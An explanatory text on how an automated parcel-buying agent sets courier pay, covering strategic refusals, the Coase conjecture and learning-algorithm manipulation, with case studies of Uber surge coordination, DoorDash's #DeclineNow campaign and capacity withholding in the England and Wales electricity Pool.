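Suppose the third courier took the parcel for $10. The calculation for tomorrow's parcel starts again at $6.09, but couriers who remember the $10 may not accept that. If they don't, the full cost of each raise includes the higher prices of later jobs.

*Worker Utility as Hysteresis* (Frydrych, 2026) looked for this kind of memory in 36,891 offers of short shifts on a Polish gig-work platform from March to May 2024. Its model gives each worker two pay thresholds instead of one reservation price. A courier might start accepting jobs at $12 and stop only when pay falls below $9. Between $9 and $12, the courier repeats their last decision.

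If that is how couriers behave, the agent can withdraw part of a raise. After winning this courier at $12, it can lower its offer to $10 and keep them. But if it drops to $8 and the courier leaves, returning to $10 won't be enough to win them back.

People may also treat the last price as normal and see anything lower as a loss, in which case the courier who got $12 would refuse $10. Frydrych also draws on this idea, although it implies the opposite about whether a buyer can withdraw a raise.

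The data are inconclusive. The study describes a controlled experiment that varied pay by 10% to 20% for randomly selected clients, but it also reports that the platform's staff sometimes raised pay on shifts that workers had already refused. Workers filled 87% of shifts paid at about the client's usual rate and only 62% of those paid 8% to 22% above it, probably because staff had raised pay on shifts that were hard to fill, not because higher pay put workers off.

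The abstract says the model confirms that pay cuts reduce acceptance more than equal rises increase it, but the results section calls the evidence suggestive and says that only a randomised experiment could establish the effect. The model's estimates are almost symmetrical near current pay, where a 10% rise increases acceptance by 4.6% and a 10% cut reduces it by 4.4%. Ordinary workers with a single reservation price could produce the same figures.

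The parcel agent's own log will have the same flaw. The agent makes high offers only on jobs that have already failed, so high offers will seem to work badly. To find out whether past high pay makes couriers refuse lower offers, the owner can run a small randomised test. After a job goes for $10, the agent chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to start the next similar job at $6.09 or $10. The owner later compares how many couriers accepted each first offer.

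## Working out whether counterparties gain by refusing

A courier who expects the agent to raise its offer may refuse one that already meets their reservation price. They may want a better price for this parcel, or to teach the agent to pay more for later ones.

### When waiting for the next offer pays

A courier who can see the next offer coming should accept the current one if

*w*₁ − *c* ≥ δ × *q* × (*w*₂ − *c*)

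- *w*₁ is the current offer and *w*₂ is the next one.
- *c* is the courier's cost, which is also the courier's reservation price.
- *q* is the chance that the job is still open when the next offer comes.
- δ, between 0 and 1, allows for delay. It is 1 for a courier who doesn't mind waiting.

Suppose the agent publicly posts the first two offers calculated earlier for the $20 parcel, $6.09 and then $7.50. A courier whose cost is $4 earns $2.09 by accepting now, or $3.50 by waiting if the job is still there. If the courier doesn't mind the delay, waiting earns more on average when the probability that the job stays open is above 2.09/3.50, or about 0.60.

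The chance that the job stays open depends on how many rivals the courier has. With costs spread evenly from $0 to $20 as before, a rival who accepts any offer above cost takes the $6.09 offer 30.5% of the time. The job therefore has a 70% chance of staying open if there is one such rival, so the courier waits, but only a 48% chance if there are two, so the courier accepts.

A courier who values the later profit 20% less because of the delay needs about a 0.75 probability of earning it to justify waiting, and so accepts even with one rival. Couriers whose costs are just below the first offer have the most reason to wait, because they earn little by accepting. With one rival and no discount for delay, every courier with a cost between $2.88 and $6.09 should wait. That is more than half of the couriers who could have accepted at a profit.

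Rivals may also wait. Suppose two couriers know that the agent will offer $6.09, $7.50 and $10 and then stop. Neither minds waiting, and if both want the job at the same price, each gets it half the time. A courier with a cost of $4 who expects the other to wait for $10 can earn $2.09 by accepting the first offer or $3.50 by accepting the second. Waiting for $10 earns $6 with probability 0.75, or $4.50 on average. Waiting is also better at every other cost between $0 and $10.

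So both couriers refuse the first two offers. The owner gains $7.50 on average, compared with $9.75 if both had accepted the first offer that covered their costs.

Even with two rivals, the courier with a cost of $4 should wait if both rivals are sure to refuse $6.09, because the chance of getting the job at $7.50 is then about 0.67. This is one reason workers sometimes organise refusals.

### Why the buyer needs a believable last offer

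The two couriers waited for $10 because they believed it was the last offer. But if both refuse $10, the agent can still gain by offering $13 for a job worth $20. Couriers who foresee this will refuse $10 too.

The economist Ronald Coase described the seller's version of this problem in 1972. A company selling a durable product wants to charge keen customers a high price and then cut the price for everyone else. Keen customers expect the cut, so they wait. If customers are patient, and the company can keep cutting prices quickly with no final date, it has to start close to the lowest price it would ever accept. This prediction is called the Coase conjecture. Likewise, a buyer who can't commit to stop raising its offers has to start close to the most it would ever pay.

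Being free to raise its offers can cost the agent's owner most of the gain. With one courier and one binding offer, the agent offers $10 and gains $5 on average, as it did with the last courier in the earlier example. Now suppose that it can make up to 200 offers and can't promise to stop, and that each round of delay reduces both sides' gains by 1%. Working backwards from the last offer shows that the agent should open at about $17.70, and its average gain falls by more than three quarters, to about $1.15.

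A real deadline protects the buyer by limiting how many offers it can make. If there is time for only three offers and the courier loses nothing by waiting, the courier waits for the third. The agent's best third offer is $10, so the agent still gains $5. An agent whose parcel must leave by 5 p.m. is therefore in a stronger position than one that can keep postponing the delivery.

The conjecture also depends on what couriers expect. If each one accepted the first offer that covered their cost, the agent could start near zero, raise its offer in tiny steps and pay barely more than the lowest reservation price. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) gives another exception, a model of a data broker who can't commit to future prices. Even when everyone is very patient, the broker's profit can be anywhere from a minimum to almost what the broker would earn with a binding commitment.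 The conjecture is therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast for every market.

### Refusing one job to get more for the next

A courier who deals with the same agent every day may refuse a job just to influence later offers. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who repeatedly offers advertising space to one buyer and learns from the refusals. The model works equally well with the roles reversed, so that the agent has a $20 parcel to send each day and looks for the lowest pay its regular courier will accept.

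Many learning programs are designed to have no regret, which means that over many rounds no single fixed action would have done noticeably better on average. This is poor protection against a counterparty that refuses strategically. A courier with a cost of $4 can refuse every offer below $19 until the agent settles on $19. The agent then has no regret, because no lower offer ever succeeded. Amin and colleagues point out that a program that learns faster settles on the higher price sooner.

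They therefore measure strategic regret, the shortfall between what the program earns and what it could have earned from the best fixed price if the other side had never refused strategically. One of their rules keeps this regret low by changing the price slowly. In the parcel version, the agent starts at $0 and, after each refusal, closes a small fixed fraction of the gap between its offer and $20. For 100 parcels the fraction is one eleventh, so the offers run $0, $1.82, $3.47 and so on, and stop rising once the courier accepts. A courier who wants a much higher price has to give up many jobs to get it.

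This works only if the courier cares much less about jobs far in the future than the agent does. If the courier values all jobs equally, no rule is safe, because the courier can always take into account how the agent will use what it learns. With 200 parcels worth $20 each, for every rule there is some courier cost at which the rule loses at least $333, and this minimum loss grows in proportion to the number of parcels.

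Fast searches are especially easy to mislead. An agent might use binary search, offering $10 first, then $5 after an acceptance or $15 after a refusal. If the courier with a cost of $4 refuses $10 once, the agent concludes that the cost is above $10 and never offers less again. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) calls binary search "too aggressive", but also proves that moving the price in only one direction until somebody accepts is wasteful, even when the other side is honest.

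Their solution is to search quickly but repeat each refused price for several rounds before changing it. Suppose each job matters 20% less to the courier than the one before. If the agent repeats every refused offer for 20 jobs, their formula implies that the courier will refuse only offers that leave it less than about $1.05 in profit. Repeating offers for only ten jobs raises that limit to more than $10, which guarantees almost nothing.

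The drawback is that parcels go by taxi while the agent waits. Over 1,000 jobs, the search can include five refused prices, so up to 100 parcels may need a taxi. This approach might be acceptable for routine deliveries, but it doesn't help with a single urgent parcel.

Both studies rely on proofs, and the second adds simulations, but neither tests real people. They assume that the other side knows the rule and plans perfectly. Their results also depend on the other side being impatient, which is plausible for an advertiser promoting a film that opens on Friday. A courier who needs money today may be impatient too, but a courier company with a year-long contract probably isn't.

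In real groups, some couriers think ahead and others don't. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) models a seller who can't commit to future prices and can't tell which buyers think ahead. In the parcel version of the paper's two-round example, if no more than about 63% of couriers think ahead, the agent should start low and raise its offer. Above that share, it should start higher and lower the next offer.

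Adding a few straightforward couriers to a mostly strategic group can even make the agent worse off, because a refusal becomes more believable when it may come from someone whose cost really is high. The agent's prospects are better over a long series of jobs. Patel and colleagues find plausible outcomes in which the side setting prices earns at least a fixed share of what it could earn with binding commitments, even if very few people are straightforward.

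### How sellers exploit an agent's past results

Many standard learning programs favour whichever action has the best average result so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can also profit from an automated buyer that weighs its history this way.

In one of their examples, converted into dollars, an item is worth $5 to the buyer half the time, $10 a quarter of the time and $20 a quarter of the time. The buyer can bid $0 or $20. For the first half of the rounds, the seller gives the item free to anyone who bids $20. After that, anyone who bids $20 pays $20.

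By then the $20 bid has an excellent record. The buyer keeps bidding $20 for $10 items until the end, and for $5 items until two thirds of the way through. The seller earns an average of $6.67 a round, compared with $5 from the best fixed price. The seller can take almost the full average value of $10 by offering more bid levels.

A ceiling prevents this trick because the buyer never bids more than the item is worth, but the seller can still gain by refusing. In a second example, the buyer can bid $5 or $10. The seller rejects $5 bids for the first third of the rounds and accepts them afterwards. When the item is worth $20, the buyer keeps bidding $10 to the end because that bid has the better total record, even though $5 would now win. The seller earns $5.83 a round and continues to gain from its early refusals after it becomes willing to accept $5.

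*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to other repeated games between a learning program and an opponent who plans ahead. Against any no-regret program, the opponent can earn roughly what they would earn by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the program choose its best response.

An opponent can sometimes beat the benchmark when the program chooses actions by their past averages. In one game where the program has three actions, the benchmark is zero, but the opponent earns an average of about 1 per round by playing one action for the first half of the game and then switching to another. After the switch, a different action would be best for the program, but that action did so badly in the first half that its average doesn't recover until the end of the game.

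The opponent can't beat the benchmark if the program has only two actions or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Neither exception covers most automated buyers, which can choose among many prices and lose value along with the counterparty when a good deal fails. A third, more useful exception applies to programs that meet a stricter standard called no swap regret. For each action, such a program checks whether a different one would have done better in the rounds where it took that action.

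Programmers can convert any ordinary no-regret program into one that meets the stricter standard, according to a review by Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) sets out to design auction bidding programs with similar protection. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) explains the aim informally as ensuring that a seller who changes tactics over time earns no more per round than from the best one-off sale.

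Full protection may be impractical when prices depend on the details of each deal. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) finds that an exact guarantee would take too much computation, so it aims for an approximate one.

These standards don't prevent ordinary holding out. If the only courier in town refuses everything below $19, the agent's best response may well be to pay $19. A better learning program protects the owner from tricks that exploit old results, but the owner still needs a way to make refusing less profitable.

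### Giving false information to an agent

Owners can also affect the price by lying to their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who tell their learning agents their costs or values and then let the agents compete. They find that people can often gain by misreporting this information to their agents.

In one example, two firms let agents decide how much to produce. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, and each earns 1/36 if both tell their agents the truth. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to cut back, and the first firm earns 1/32. But when both firms choose their best lie, each reports 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

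The same arithmetic applies to two companies whose agents buy deliveries from one group of couriers. Suppose each delivery is worth $20, and pay starts at $10 and rises with the total number of deliveries. If both companies tell their agents the true value, pay settles at $16.67. One company can increase its profit by 12.5% by telling its agent that a delivery is worth $22.50 while the other stays honest. If both exaggerate, they end up reporting $22, pay rises to $18 and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest. An owner who exaggerates the value should still set the ceiling at the true $20.

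Couriers with their own agents can do something similar. If a courier's agent uses a trip cost of $8 instead of $4, it will refuse offers of $6.09 and $7.50 without any instruction to hold out, so inspecting its program wouldn't reveal the strategy.

In some of the two-action games that Kolumbus and Nisan study, each side can gain if only it lies, but if both choose their best lie, they earn exactly what they would have earned by telling the truth. These results are long-run averages for no-regret agents, so they may not apply to a negotiation that lasts only a few rounds.

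### Remedies and their costs

The next table uses the $20 parcel again, with two couriers who don't mind waiting. Except in the first row, the couriers choose whatever earns them most and believe the agent will stop when it says it will.

| Rule | Chance of filling the job | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $6.09, $7.50, $10, if couriers never hold out | 75% | $9.75 |
| $6.09, $7.50, $10, with holding out | 75% | $7.50 |
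| One binding offer of $8.45 to both | 67% | $7.70 |
| $7.50 to one courier, then $10 to the other, never returning to the first | 69% | $7.81 |
| Very small raises from $7.50 to $10, then stop | 75% | $8.33 |

Smaller raises work best here because a courier who waits gains only a few cents each time and risks losing the job to the other courier. But going from $7.50 to $10 in ten-cent steps, with five minutes between offers, takes over two hours. Longer gaps between raises discourage couriers who mind waiting, though they also use up time before the deadline.

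Small raises also don't stop every courier from waiting. With one rival who never holds out, the courier with a cost of $4 accepts an offer of $6.09 if the next offer is at most $7.01, but a courier with a cost of $6 accepts it only if the next offer is at most about $6.13.

**A binding last offer** stops couriers from holding out for a higher one. With a single offer of $8.45, a third of parcels go by taxi, although the couriers who refused would all have accepted some price below the $20 taxi fare. Couriers must also believe the offer is final. A spending limit should enforce it, and the owner shouldn't override the limit for an important parcel, because couriers may then expect another exception.

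If the agent never returns to a courier who refused, each courier gets one offer and gains nothing on this job by refusing it. For this to work, the agent has to approach couriers privately and recognise them if they come back under another name. It also loses couriers who were briefly busy or never saw the message. If it approaches the same couriers tomorrow, they may still refuse today to influence tomorrow's offer.

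**Paying early accepters the later price.** An agent with a batch of similar jobs can promise every courier the highest price it eventually pays for any of them. Couriers have little reason to delay, but each raise applies to the whole batch. Suppose couriers take four of ten parcels at $6.09, three at $7.50 and three at $10. Paying the accepted price for each parcel costs $76.86, while paying $10 for every parcel costs $100. The promise also works badly if one company controls many of the couriers, because the company can hold some back to raise the pay of the rest.

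Randomly raising the offer after two or eight minutes, instead of always after five, stops couriers from returning exactly when the price changes. It does little to discourage a courier who is happy to wait, because the average delay is the same. A random chance of no raise at all discourages waiting more. If the agent tosses a coin after the $6.09 offer and either raises to $7.50 or calls the taxi, the courier with a cost of $4 and one rival has only a 35% chance of finding the job at $7.50, and so accepts $6.09. But half of the parcels left after the first offer then go by taxi immediately.

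For repeated jobs, the agent can instead choose each offer at random and ignore past refusals. Amin and colleagues note that the other side then has no reason to refuse a profitable price. Doing this permanently is expensive. With one courier per job, the agent gains $3.33 on average from random offers between $0 and $20, compared with $5 from always offering $10.

An agent can make random offers for a while and then set prices from what it has learned. But couriers may lie about details that affect their pay, such as their location. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a pricing method that starts with random prices and then corrects for this kind of misreporting. The method works best if the price-setter knows how costly it is to fake the details.

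Adding a third courier helps the buyer more than any of the rule changes in the table. The fixed $7.40 offer to three couriers, calculated earlier, gains $9.45 on average, which is $1.75 more than the best binding offer to two. The buyer can therefore justify paying up to $1.75 per parcel to reach the third courier, for example by posting on a second platform. The benefit disappears if the couriers agree to refuse together.

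## How drivers, couriers and power generators learned to make automated pay rise

In May 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, DC, were switching off their apps at the same moment. The pricing software detected a shortage and added a surge fee, and the drivers then switched back on to collect it. One driver said they knew when the planes landed and went offline five minutes before. The fee would rise by "$10, $12, sometimes $19", according to the interview quoted in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019).

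The drivers said their pay no longer covered their expenses. Lyft replied that most of its drivers made about $20 an hour and that it could remove people who tampered with fares. Uber said that the behaviour was not widespread and that it had technical safeguards against it.

These drivers changed how many of them were available, which the software used to set the price, so they didn't have to refuse any offers. An agent that raises its offer whenever few couriers are online has the same weakness, even if it ignores refusals.

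The idea predates 2019. A University of Warwick press release from August 2017 describes a study by Möhlmann, Zalmanson and Henfridsson, who interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum. One post read "Guys stay logged off until surge". When another driver warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week. Interviews and posts like these are good evidence that drivers understood the rule and tried to exploit it, but not of how often they succeeded. Zalmanson later told Youn that the team had found "some incidents" of attempted coordination.

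### When two drivers gain by going offline

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, explain the incentive with a game between two drivers. On average there are *D* riders, where *D* is between 1 and 2. If *S* drivers are online and *S* is less than *D*, the fare is

base fare + maximum surge fee × (*D* − *S*)/*D*

Riders pay the base fare unless the software has raised it. A driver who has gone offline can come back and accept a rider at the higher fare before the software reacts.

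- If both drivers stay online, each gets a rider with probability *D*/2.
- If only one goes offline, the other is sure of a rider. The offline driver gets one with probability *D* − 1.
- If both go offline, the fare reaches its maximum, and each again gets a rider with probability *D*/2.

Suppose the base fare is $10 and the maximum surge fee is $10. The table gives one driver's average earnings.

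| Demand | This driver | Other driver online | Other driver offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 riders | Stays online | $7.50 | $13.33 |
| 1.5 riders | Goes offline | $6.67 | $15.00 |
| 1.8 riders | Stays online | $9.00 | $14.44 |
| 1.8 riders | Goes offline | $11.56 | $18.00 |

With 1.5 riders, each driver does best by copying the other, so staying online together and going offline together are both stable. The drivers need some way to agree before they will risk going offline. One driver quoted in the research on surge pricing wanted a large sign at the entrance to Los Angeles airport telling other drivers when to log back on.

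With 1.8 riders, going offline earns more whatever the other driver does. Drivers then don't have to trust each other, or even talk.

Drivers find it harder to cooperate when riders are scarce and the surge fee is small. With 1.2 riders and a maximum fee of $5, two drivers earn $6 each if both stay online and $9 each if both go offline. But a driver who stays online while the other is offline earns $10.83, so the agreement doesn't hold. Cooperation is also harder when riders give up as the fare rises, because an offline driver may come back to find nobody waiting.

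The game leaves out the cost of waiting. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) includes it in a model with many drivers and a price that moves gradually. Drivers leave when the price falls below one level and return when it rises to a higher one, and the price then falls until they leave again. This cycle can be an equilibrium, in which no driver gains by acting differently alone.

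Yet Yu and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently dense market these cycles reduce drivers' total earnings after waiting costs. Some drivers collect the high price, but many others accept trips for less than the steady price as the price falls, and drivers wait longer. Riders who get a car may pay less on average, while others can't get one at any price during the shutdown. The drivers at Reagan National clearly believed they gained, but neither study measured their earnings.

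### Searching for the same pattern in 59 urban areas

Schröder and colleagues also recorded about 28 million Uber fare estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019. They subtracted the part of each fare that depends on the trip's distance and duration, which left the surge fee.

At Reagan National on 4 June, the fee repeatedly jumped to about $10 between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., for about 20 minutes at a time. Passenger numbers don't explain this well. An appendix to the 2020 preprint compares the fee with the number of seats on arriving aircraft, and the highest correlation that evening was 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The comparison assumes that every flight was equally full and that the same share of passengers wanted an Uber, so it could miss some changes in demand. Uber's premium service had almost no surges there that day.

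The full data covered 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. The researchers had no record of how many drivers were online, so they looked for suspicious surges in the fares alone:

1. They divided each fare by the base cost of the trip at that moment, so that long and short trips were comparable.
2. They calculated how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next.
3. They separated small, slow changes, which usually come from traffic, from large, fast ones, which come from the surge fee. Typical sizes were about 0.3% and 5% of the base cost.
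4. They looked for routes where the fast changes were as large and frequent as at Reagan National.

Six routes stood out, two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. All had repeated surges, particularly in the evening.

This doesn't prove that drivers in those cities manipulated fares, and Schröder and colleagues say it doesn't show that every surge there was artificial. Trains arriving at a station every half hour could cause regular surges without any help from drivers, and so could the pricing rule itself. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Freund and van Ryzin in which a rule with only two prices, high and low, makes the supply of drivers rise and fall in cycles without any coordination. The preprint's appendix also reports no clear dividing line between places with suspicious surges and places without them.

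The case for manipulation is much stronger at Reagan National because drivers described it on camera. Elsewhere, the best evidence would be records of when individual drivers logged off and on, which Uber has but outsiders don't. The owner of an automated buyer may be able to get this kind of information. If the same ten couriers log off within a minute of each other and come back just after each raise, that is much stronger evidence of manipulation than the price pattern.

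### #DeclineNow and the $7 rule

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos delivered food for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley. They noticed that when one courier declined a job, the platform offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow to urge couriers to reject anything below $7. When Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) described the campaign, DoorDash's minimum was $3 and the group had 40,000 members. DoorDash itself says it pays more for less popular offers, which fits what the two men noticed.

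A courier who declines a job here usually makes it more valuable for somebody else, unlike one who waits for the next public offer. Each member of #DeclineNow gains only if other members decline jobs too.

A calculation shows how many couriers have to join. Suppose a job starts at $3, the platform offers it to one randomly chosen courier at a time, and each refusal adds 25 cents. Members refuse everything below $7, and everyone else accepts any offer. The job reaches $7 only after 16 refusals in a row.

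| Share of couriers who refuse | Chance that the job reaches $7 | Average pay for the job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost zero | $3.25 |
| 90% | 19% | $4.83 |
| 99% | 85% | $6.68 |

Even if nine in ten couriers refuse, most jobs go to the tenth, who also collects the raises that the others caused. This may be why the group's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum. One former moderator told Bloomberg News, "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work". Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, pointed out that DoorDash could pay bonuses to attract new couriers who knew nothing about the campaign.

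Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. One test would be to compare similar jobs offered in the same weeks in areas with many members and areas with few. That would be better than comparing pay before and after the group started in October 2019, because DoorDash announced a new pay system the next month and the pandemic soon changed the demand for deliveries.

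Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports a small test run by couriers themselves. Those who accepted every job grossed $12.41 an hour over about nine hours, while those who chose their jobs grossed $21.15. This supports being selective, but it doesn't show that refusals made DoorDash pay more, although it is sometimes treated as evidence of that. A courier who skips the worst jobs would earn more per hour even if DoorDash never raised an offer.

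Many of the refusals may also have reflected real costs. Vice reports that the campaign allowed 57.5 cents a mile for car costs, the rate in US tax rules. At that rate a six-mile delivery costs the courier $3.45, so a courier who accepts $3 loses money even before counting time. Refusing $6.50 for a one-mile trip looks more like holding out for more pay. A buyer that records only "declined" can't distinguish these cases. DoorDash made this harder by leaving low pay off the list of reasons its app offered when Levy declined a $3.50 job in front of a reporter.

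Hospitals that raise pay for unfilled shifts could also teach nurses to wait. Henry Mayo, a hospital in the Los Angeles area, moves its pay up or down by 5% depending on how popular a shift is, and managers can add more at the last minute. Bryan's *Healthcare Enters the Gig Economy* warns that nurses may wait for these last-minute additions, but gives no figures on whether they do. One Los Angeles hospital offered $106 an hour for intensive care on Easter Sunday. At that rate, a 5% rise would add about $64 to a 12-hour shift, and a nurse who waited for it could easily lose the shift to someone else. Large last-minute bonuses are more likely to be worth waiting for, and a hospital could check whether nurses are waiting by comparing how early they book shifts before and after it introduces the bonuses.

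### Power stations that were missing when the price was set

Electricity companies in England and Wales had a much larger sum to gain by appearing scarce. From 1990 to 2001 they sold almost all their power through a daily market called the Pool. Besides a price for energy, the Pool paid generators for having power stations available. Green (2004), in *Did English Generators Play Cournot*, gives the formula for this capacity payment:

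chance of a shortage × (value of lost power − energy price)

The value of lost power was the assumed cost to customers of a power cut. It began at £2,000 per megawatt-hour and rose with inflation. With an energy price of £25, a 0.1% chance of a shortage added about £2 per megawatt-hour. Available stations received this payment even if the Pool didn't need them to generate.

A company could therefore raise the payment by declaring fewer stations available. British Gas Trading's *Anomalous Pool Prices during 2000* (2000) estimated that the payment rose about tenfold for each 2,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity lost. On that estimate, a company with 5,000 MW available could withdraw 500 MW and raise a £2 payment to £3.56. Its hourly income from capacity payments would rise from £10,000 to about £16,000, even though it would be paid for only 4,500 MW.

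A company with only one 500 MW station would earn nothing if it withdrew that station. The same estimate implies that a small withdrawal pays only for companies with more than about 870 MW. The two largest, National Power and PowerGen, inherited 29,000 MW and 20,000 MW in 1990. They had sold much of their output in advance at agreed prices, which weakened their immediate incentive to withdraw capacity, but high Pool prices could still help them get better contracts later.

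PowerGen used the Pool's capacity payment formula to raise its income in the summer and early autumn of 1991. Each day it declared some stations unavailable for the next day, so the Pool calculated a higher capacity payment. PowerGen then declared the stations available again and collected the payment, which the Pool could no longer change. PowerGen stopped after the regulator criticised it.

The Pool then began to use each station's highest availability over eight days, so a station had to be unavailable for more than a week before its absence affected the payment. Companies could still gain by delaying the return of a station that had been out for longer, and Green mentions plenty of anecdotal evidence that they sometimes did.

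Wolak and Patrick (2001) studied four years of prices, quantities and bids in *The Impact of Market Rules and Market Structure*, and argue that the two big companies used their availability declarations to push prices far above cost for short periods. According to Green's summary of their evidence, average availability fell from 51,000 MW in the peak winter months to 43,800 MW in the rest of the year, and the two companies' stations were available less often than comparable ones in North America.

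Green doesn't think this is conclusive. A British station counted as unavailable if its owner had sent the staff home because nobody was likely to need it, whereas American rules would still count it as available. Withdrawing a station when demand is low may save money without affecting the price.

Green instead compares capacity payments with the cost of keeping a spare station open, about £6 to £25 per kilowatt a year. Payments were well above that range in several years, reaching £42.59 in 1995/6, but averaged £18.36 over the life of the Pool. Some of the high payments had other explanations, such as strikes in France that increased exports. Green concludes that the evidence for large-scale withholding is weak.

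The yearly test can miss short episodes. In 1991/2, when PowerGen undoubtedly manipulated the payment, the total was only £13.73, well within the competitive range. Green's result makes it unlikely that generators kept payments too high throughout the 1990s, but it doesn't rule out the brief, profitable episodes that Wolak and Patrick describe.

Mistakes in the formula could look just like manipulation. Capacity payments in July 1999 were five times as high as a year earlier, even though spare capacity was slightly higher. *Rises in Pool Prices in July* (1999), a report by the energy regulator Ofgem, traced the increase to the mix of power stations and the complex rules. The formula tended to treat new stations as unreliable, and a long breakdown at one nuclear station caused half of the increase.

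In September 2000 capacity payments came to more than £500 million. British Gas Trading, which had to buy from the Pool and so wanted lower payments, complained that the formula ignored between 4,000 and 10,000 MW of capacity. Ofgem investigated and also blamed the formula for that month's prices. But earlier that summer Ofgem had acted against Edison Mission Energy for withdrawing 480 MW. British Gas Trading estimated that a withdrawal of that size would raise the payment by about 74%. Edison returned the capacity, and Ofgem took no further action.

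The formula was hard to repair because capacity payments also encouraged generators to keep spare stations ready. British Gas Trading proposed counting much more of the capacity as reliable, but Ofgem's *Appeal of resolutions in respect of anomalous prices in the electricity pool* (2001) warned that this would practically abolish the payments and could leave generators with too little reason to keep those stations ready. A new trading system replaced the Pool in March 2001.

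### How buyers and platforms have fought back

According to Schröder and colleagues, Uber capped the surge fee at Reagan National after the press reports. The peaks in their data are all about $10 high because of this cap, which means the repeated surges continued after Uber imposed it.

In the two-driver game with 1.8 riders, a driver always earns more by going offline when the maximum fee is $10, and this is still true at $3. Staying online becomes the only stable choice when the maximum is below about $2.20, but a fee that small would do little to relieve a real shortage.

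Lowering a cap can even lead more drivers to go offline when riders are sensitive to price. Suppose each extra dollar puts off 1.5% of the 1.8 riders. If the fee is capped at $30, one driver goes offline and the other stays online, because a $40 fare would put off almost half the riders. If the platform lowers the cap to $10, more riders remain at the highest fare and both drivers go offline. A parcel agent's cap therefore won't necessarily stop couriers from creating shortages.

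Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor instead. Drivers in their model leave because the price has fallen too low, and a floor prevents that. As a rule of thumb, they set the floor at the price where twice as many people would request rides as at the best steady price. For the parcel agent, this is an argument against returning to a very low first offer after every success. The drawback is that the owner pays more than necessary on quiet days, when some couriers would have accepted less.

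Uber used to multiply fares during a surge and later began adding a fixed dollar amount. Suppose drivers normally earn $1 a minute. A multiplier of 1.5 adds $5 to a ten-minute trip and $30 to an hour-long one, so drivers have a strong reason to turn down short trips. A fixed surge fee of $10 adds the same to both. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) finds that multiplying underpays short trips and adding somewhat overpays them, compared with pay that gives drivers no reason to pick and choose. The paper argues that the added amount matters more than the multiplier for removing drivers' incentive to be selective.

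This addresses which trips drivers accept, not whether they log off together. The drivers at Reagan National quoted their surges in dollars, which suggests they were already exploiting an added fee.

DoorDash showed couriers a guaranteed minimum before they accepted a job but sometimes hid part of the tip. The company said this gave more couriers a chance at valuable deliveries. Some couriers ran an old version of the app on a second phone to see the full amount.

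Hiding pay can also cause the refusals it is meant to prevent. In an example from Vice, a job that displays $13 turns out to pay $20. A courier who wants at least $15 would refuse it, and a buyer that treats the refusal as a sign of low pay would then raise an offer that was already high enough.

DoorDash rewarded acceptance by giving "Top Dasher" status to couriers who accepted at least 70% of offers and met other conditions. Top Dashers got priority for new orders and could work when the app was limiting the number of couriers. Levy, who declined about 99% of offers, worked without the status. In the couriers' own test, selective couriers grossed $8.74 an hour more than those who accepted everything. If that gap is even roughly typical, priority alone is a weak reward. A stronger reward might persuade couriers to accept jobs that lose them money, and the buyer would then learn less from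 their acceptances.

The Pool's eight-day rule worked against PowerGen's original trick because it removed the benefit of withdrawing for a day. A parcel agent could similarly count every courier who was near the depot in the past hour, instead of only those online now. A five-minute log-off then wouldn't trigger a raise, but the agent would take longer to notice when couriers had really gone home.

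*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) reviews earlier work that modelled two other remedies for coordinated log-offs, bonuses and freeze periods. With a freeze period, the parcel agent could, for example, make couriers who log off just before a raise wait 15 minutes for their next offer. A coordinated group would then miss most of the surge, but the wait would also penalise a courier whose phone battery had died.

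## Keeping automated advertising bids from running up

An autobidder can turn an advertiser's budget and target into bids in thousands of ad auctions a day. Many treat slow spending as a failure and raise their bids.

### From a budget to a bid

Suppose a shop that sells lamps pays for clicks on its ads.

1. The shop sets a budget of $100 a day and a target cost of $10 per sale, on average.
2. Someone opens a page with room for an ad. The autobidder predicts a 5% chance that a click from this person will lead to a sale, so at the target cost the click is worth 5% of $10, or $0.50.
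3. The autobidder multiplies $0.50 by its bid multiplier, a single number that scales all its bids. If the multiplier is 0.6, it bids $0.30.
4. The ad platform runs an auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If that is $0.22, the shop pays $0.22. If the shop loses, it pays nothing, unlike in contests where losers also pay.
5. Every so often, the autobidder compares its spending or its cost per sale with the plan and changes the multiplier.

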